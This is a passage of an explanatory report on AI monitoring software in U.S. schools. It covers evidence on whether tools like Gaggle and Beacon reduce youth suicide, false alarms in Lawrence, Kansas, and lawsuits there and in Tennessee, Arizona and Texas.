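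### The first outcome study, and a better one

Bryan and Lurye reported in their March 2025 investigation that no independent research showed that monitoring measurably reduced suicide or violence. Soon afterward, a preprint titled *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compared 65 counties where schools had made sustained use of Beacon, a tool for detecting suicide risk made by Gaggle's rival GoGuardian, with 1,236 other counties. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change over time in places that didn't adopt something from the change in places that did. The two groups had similar suicide rates before the pandemic. In 2021–22 the average youth suicide rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the gap remained after adjustment for demographics and region.

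This is the best evidence so far that monitoring prevents suicide, but the effect looks too large. SPRC's *Impact of the Garrett Lee Smith Youth Suicide Prevention Program* (2019) describes a similar comparison for a comprehensive, community-based prevention program. Youth suicide rates a year later were 0.9 per 100,000 lower in the 525 counties with the program than in matched counties without it, a reduction of very roughly a tenth. It would be surprising if alerts alone had more than twice that effect. County figures also include young people whose schools didn't use Beacon. If Beacon covered half of a county's young people and didn't affect the rest, suicides among those covered would have had to fall by more than 50%.

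A more likely explanation is that counties whose schools bought Beacon and kept using it differed in other ways, such as having more counselors or a different experience of the pandemic. According to the abstract, "causal inferences are limited." GoGuardian acknowledged this in its announcement but said in the same sentence that the findings "strongly suggest" a meaningful role for tools like Beacon.

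Simple before-and-after comparisons are even weaker evidence. AJMC (2026) reports on a JAMA study estimating that suicides among people aged 15 to 34 were 11% below the expected number after the national 988 crisis line launched. If a district bought Gaggle around that time and then saw fewer suicides, the drop could be due to the crisis line or to chance, since most districts have very few student suicides in any year.

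A randomized rollout would be much more convincing. Suppose 200 districts want monitoring software. Researchers could randomly choose half to start now, have the rest start in two years, and compare the two groups. Both groups would consist of districts that wanted the software, which would remove the main weakness of the Beacon study.

The trial would have to be large. With a million students in each group and a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, there would be about 100 suicides in each group each year, and a difference of 15 could easily arise by chance. Researchers should also measure more common outcomes, such as emergency visits for self-harm and suicide attempts that students report in anonymous surveys. The surveys would have to be on paper or a system the school doesn't monitor. They should also cover outing, discipline, police contact and whether students have stopped looking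 for help. Adding counselors for a random half of each group would show whether alerts help only where someone has time to respond.

Districts could learn much about the software without waiting for a trial. CSBA's *New research explores the use of AI tools in identifying students* reports that the RAND researchers recommended that schools track what happens to students after an alert and that companies share data so that others can evaluate the software. A district could have a clinician assess a random sample of flagged students to estimate the rate of false alarms. It could also check how many students hospitalized for self-harm had never triggered an alert, as a first estimate of missed cases.

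## Lawrence, Kansas, and other lawsuits over flagged writing

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, began using Gaggle in November 2023. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, analyzed the results, which the AP obtained through a public records request. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them nonissues, including over 200 false alarms from homework.

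These are probably the most useful public figures on Gaggle's false alarms, because the people judging the alerts worked for the district that had chosen the software. They show a false-alarm rate far above the less than 1% that Gaggle advertises. But officials did not dismiss roughly 400 of the alerts, and they say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If "dozens" means 50, that is one threat for every 24 alerts, which many schools would accept if a false alarm took only a few minutes. "Sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good," school board member Anne Costello said in July 2024.

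Administrators in Lawrence called students from one photography class to the principal's office because Gaggle had mistakenly flagged their pictures for nudity. The software had already removed the photographs from the students' Google Drives, so the students had to show from backups on their own devices that the pictures were harmless. The district later adjusted the settings. Natasha Torkzaban, who graduated in 2024, said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health."

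Student journalists at Lawrence High School also found that Gaggle stopped flagged emails from reaching their recipients. Student Press Law Center's *Lawrence HS censors student journalists after they sue district* (2025) explains that this could delay a message from a student asking for help. According to Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*, the journalists also wrote test messages about self-harm, which Gaggle failed to detect. A few tests aren't enough to estimate how often Gaggle misses real messages, but they show that a student who writes about self-harm can't count on an adult seeing it.

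The journalists had an extra reason to object because they kept notes and confidential material from sources in their school accounts. They argued that scanning those files violated the First Amendment and two Kansas laws: the shield law, which protects reporters' sources, and the Student Publications Act of 1992, which gives student editors control over most of what they publish. In April 2024 administrators agreed to exempt the journalists.

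Whether the district kept that promise is in dispute. The Student Press Law Center, which advised the students, reported in 2025 that the district had agreed to exempt the journalists' files from Gaggle's monitoring. The students allege that it never did so, and Smith reports that the monitoring continued. In October 2025 the district told a court that Gaggle no longer monitored journalism students. By then the district had stopped using Gaggle on anyone, so the statement doesn't show whether it kept its promise in 2024.

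### The students' constitutional claims

On August 1, 2025, nine current and former students of Lawrence's two high schools sued in federal court in *Tell v. Lawrence Board of Education*. Their lawyer had demanded in May 2024 that the district stop the monitoring, according to *Victory court notes journalism advisers legal protections* (2025), an article in Lawrence High's student newspaper, The Budget. The district refused, and in July the board voted to renew the contract. The students want the court to declare the monitoring unconstitutional, order an end to it, and award damages.

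Their First Amendment claim is partly about prior restraint, which means blocking speech before publication instead of punishing it afterward, and which courts view with special suspicion. The students say Gaggle removed drafts and artwork before they could publish them and let administrators see journalists' unfinished work. The removals are the stronger example, because an administrator who only reads a draft has not stopped anyone from publishing it.

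Schools have more power over student publications than other public bodies have over newspapers. In *Hazelwood School District v. Kuhlmeier* (1988), the Supreme Court let schools edit school-sponsored newspapers for legitimate educational reasons. The Kansas act takes away much of that power, but a state law can't change what the First Amendment requires. *Hazelwood* also has little bearing on a private poem or a photograph that nobody meant to print in the school paper.

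The students also say the monitoring chilled their speech. In a passage of the complaint that Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) quoted in a brief for a similar case, they say they refrained from saving lawful photography, creative writing and journalistic drafts to district accounts. Self-censorship alone may not be enough to sue over. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held that people could not sue over an army surveillance program merely because knowing about it made them cautious. They had to show a more concrete injury. A student whose photographs disappeared can probably show one, but it would be harder for a student who only stopped writing poems on a school laptop.

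The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The main case on searches in schools is *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), whose facts appear in a guide for students, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *The Bill of Rights and You*. School officials suspected that a girl had cigarettes and searched her purse. They found the cigarettes, some marijuana and a list of students who owed her money. The Supreme Court upheld the search and said schools need neither a warrant nor probable cause. A search must instead pass a two-part test:

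- It must be justified at the start, which ordinarily means reasonable grounds to suspect that it will turn up evidence that the student broke the law or a school rule.
- Its scope must be reasonably related to its purpose, and not excessively intrusive given the student's age and sex and the nature of the suspected offense.

Gaggle scans every student's files before anyone suspects anything, so the scan fails the first part of the test if that test always requires suspicion of a particular student. The complaint, as Smith quotes it, describes "suspicionless searches and seizures of student expression" on a scale no court has upheld.

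But *T.L.O.* left open whether schools always need such suspicion, and the Court has since twice said they don't. It allowed random drug tests of student athletes in *Vernonia School District v. Acton* (1995) and of students in other extracurricular activities in *Board of Education v. Earls* (2002). In both cases it weighed the students' privacy and the intrusiveness of the test against the school's need. This reasoning is probably the district's best argument, because suicide is at least as serious as drug use and most students would rather have software scan an essay than give a urine sample.

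The students can reasonably reply that a drug test reveals only whether someone took certain drugs, while Gaggle can expose anything a student writes. They can also point out that the drug tests covered students who had chosen to join a team or club. When a father in Lawrence tried to opt his son out of Gaggle, the deputy superintendent and the board's president told him that was not possible, according to The Lawrence Times' *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit* (2025).

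### The district's defense

The district does not deny that it monitored students, but argues that the monitoring was lawful. Its main arguments appear in the Lawrence Journal-World article *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents*.

One argument is that the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) permitted the monitoring and "perhaps even required" it. Even if CIPA did require the monitoring, a federal statute can't authorize a search that the Constitution forbids.

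The district also says students had no reasonable expectation of privacy on platforms the school owns. This is convincing for an essay that a student is about to hand in, but less so for a private email written at home, especially by a student who has no other computer. The Kansas Press Association's *In loco parentis, or just plain loco* (2025) recounts the complaint's allegation that Gaggle flagged messages students sent from their own phones through school Gmail accounts. The district can answer that these were still school accounts, so the dispute is about whether the account or the circumstances should decide how private a message is.

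The district argues that free speech protections did not cover the flagged material because it could involve obscenity, child pornography or threats. But its own officials dismissed most of the alerts as nonissues, which undercuts this argument. The district also says the software "merely flagged and temporarily quarantined" material. Smith reports that some files disappeared without warning, so how long students lost access is a factual question for the trial. Even a temporary quarantine near deadline could keep a story out of an issue of a student newspaper.

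The district's oddest argument is that students could have avoided monitoring by using Microsoft 365, which the district also provided but did not monitor. This helps show that students had a choice, provided they knew about this option and teachers accepted work done there. But it weakens the district's other defenses. If federal law required the district to scan Google accounts, it is hard to see why equivalent tools could go unscanned. A student in danger could have written about it in Microsoft Word, and Gaggle would not have scanned it.

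### The rulings so far

The first ruling concerned coverage of the lawsuit. In August 2025 Lawrence High's principal, Quentin Rials, barred The Budget from reporting on the case, according to the students' court filings. A lawyer for the district confirmed on August 14 that the ban was over. The students still asked for an emergency order, saying a teachers' union representative had warned the editor that the paper's adviser could lose her job if the paper published.

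Judge Kathryn Vratil of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas denied the request in her *Memorandum and Order* (2025). She noted that the school district had rescinded the ban, and she found no evidence that it meant to reimpose it. She also noted that Kansas law protects advisers who refuse to censor students. The Budget then published its story.

In late October the district asked the court to dismiss much of the case, partly because its Gaggle contract had expired that summer. Superintendent Jeanice Swift declared that the district "has stopped using Gaggle to monitor students." The filings did not mention that the district had replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, a similar monitoring product. Swift acknowledged the switch when Smith asked about it, and said it would save about $35,000 that year. The district had agreed to pay Gaggle $53,000 for 2024–25. The school board never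 voted on the change, and its president said the price was too low to require a vote.

In April 2026, Vratil ruled on the motion and removed the school board as a defendant because it is not legally separate from the district. She also removed Rials and an assistant principal, Greg Farley. Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* (2026) reports that she dismissed graduates' requests for an injunction or declaration because the district no longer monitors them. The slow pace of the case is therefore a problem for the students, since the court can order the district to stop only if at least one plaintiff is still enrolled when it decides.

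The First and Fourth Amendment claims against the district survived. Vratil held that changing vendors did not end the dispute, because the defendants otherwise "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior," according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. If it did, a district could escape any lawsuit of this kind by repeatedly switching vendors. The ruling only lets the case continue, and no judge has yet decided whether the monitoring in Lawrence violated anyone's constitutional rights.

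The students' clearest win so far came under the Kansas Open Records Act (KORA), which gives the public a right to government records. On October 30, 2025, student journalists requested contracts, costs and internal messages about the switch to ManagedMethods. The district acknowledged the requests but produced nothing for months. It said the requests could involve about 10,000 documents and cost almost $13,000 to process, and argued that the students were using KORA to get around a pause in the exchange of evidence in their lawsuit. In April, Vratil found that the district had violated KORA and ordered it to respond.

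In June Vratil also found that the district had not acted in good faith. Swift had testified that the district delayed because it was concerned about student privacy, the requests were unusually broad and it was uncertain about the litigation. According to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*, Vratil answered that KORA lets agencies redact private information and object to excessive requests, and the district had done neither in time. She called its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing." She also cited evidence that officials were concerned with managing public perception of the monitoring.

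On July 27, 2026, Vratil set the district's payment to the students' lawyers at $112,425 in fees and $1,055 in costs, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026). That is more than three times the annual savings the district expected from switching vendors. The award is a penalty for secrecy about monitoring, not evidence that the monitoring itself was illegal.

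The jury trial is set for January 4, 2027, and the court expects it to last eight to ten days. On September 30, Schneider (2026) reported in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that the case was still headed for trial in January. Suzana Kennedy, one of the plaintiffs, told him that the slow pace frustrated her but that she still thought the case was worth pursuing to the end.

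### An arrest in Tennessee

A false alarm in Tennessee had much worse consequences than any known in Lawrence. In August 2023, a 13-year-old eighth grader at Fairview Middle School, near Nashville, was chatting with friends through her school email. They teased her about her complexion and called her Mexican, which she isn't. When one asked what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her before the morning was over.

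Her family says that officers interrogated her, strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight, and that her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court then put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation. Her mother, Lesley Mathis, called the comment "wrong" and "stupid" but said the context showed it was not a threat.

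Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended. He would have preferred the school to see the message as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment." He has a point, since Gaggle neither called the police nor ordered the house arrest. But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to law enforcement. In a state with such a law, a company that alerts a school to a sentence like this one should expect the school to tell the police.

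The girl's parents and another family sued the Williamson County school board, not Gaggle. The board argued that state law required it to suspend her and call the police whether or not the threat was serious. Judge Aleta Trauger wrote that this reading "leads to absurdity" and asked whether it would cover a threat to cast a magical killing spell. In November 2024 she let the families proceed with their claim that the suspensions violated the students' right to due process, ProPublica reported the following January. She found the claim plausible but did not decide whether the board was liable.

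### An unsent email in Arizona

*Merrill v. Marana Unified School District* concerns a joke that a student typed in a draft email and never sent. One morning before school, a sophomore near Tucson was at home with his mother, drafting an email to his English teacher about a bad grade. He typed and deleted several jokes. The last was "GANG GANG GIMME A BETTER GRADE OR I SHOOT UP DA SKOOL HOMIE," which he read aloud to his mother in a silly voice before deleting it. Within an hour the principal phoned to say that Gaggle had flagged a threat.

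A principal who sees that sentence without the silly voice has good reason to call about it, but the district's response after the call is harder to justify. The mother explained that she had been there and that it was a joke, and her son had no disciplinary record. The district still suspended him for ten days and required him to attend counseling, according to AALRR's *Constitutional Challenges to AI Monitoring Systems in Public Schools*, an analysis by a law firm that advises school districts. The family sued in federal court in 2025, claiming violations of free speech and due process.

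Marana used three monitoring products, Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly, and the principal named Gaggle as the one that caught the draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief concludes that the tool was apparently Gaggle's Web Activity Monitoring, which works inside the Chrome browser and which the company advertises as capturing "drafts, and unsent content." This is consistent with the screenshot the school received, which showed text that the student had deleted almost at once.

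The free-speech claim depends largely on whether the student's speech legally counts as on campus. Under *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), schools may punish on-campus speech that substantially disrupts school or invades the rights of others. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Mahanoy Area School District v. B. L.* (2021) that schools have less power over off-campus speech. The school had suspended a girl from the junior varsity cheerleading squad for a profane social media post made off campus on a Saturday. The Court sided with her and warned that if schools could regulate speech both on and off campus, they would control everything a student says all day.

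Marana argues that a student using a school laptop and account is on campus wherever he is. If the court agrees, a student whose family can't afford another computer may never be off campus online. EFF raises this strong objection to a blanket rule in support of the family. Rejecting the rule would not decide the whole case, because *Mahanoy* left schools some authority over off-campus threats against teachers and students and over school computer use. In the federal circuit that covers Arizona, a school must show that off-campus speech had a sufficient connection to it and posed a credible threat of violence. The draft was plainly about school, but the boy performed the line for his mother and then deleted it, so it was hardly a credible threat.

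Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron*, suspects that the student has a strong case and adds that he showed the restraint schools want to teach by deciding not to send the joke. The case was still pending when Dunn wrote in September. A win for the student would limit what schools can punish, but it might not stop them from scanning. The Lawrence suit challenges the scanning itself, so it could affect far more students.

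### A failed records suit in Texas

The public knows how often Lawrence's alerts were false alarms because of a successful records request, but a similar request in Texas failed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, asked the Grapevine-Colleyville school district for records on its use of AI to monitor students' laptops and tablets. The district withheld key information that it said state law exempted from disclosure, and the institute sued on March 12, 2025. On March 12, 2026, the trial court ruled for the district without a trial, according to the institute's case page, *Knight Institute v. Grapevine-Colleyville Independent School District*, which lists the case as concluded.
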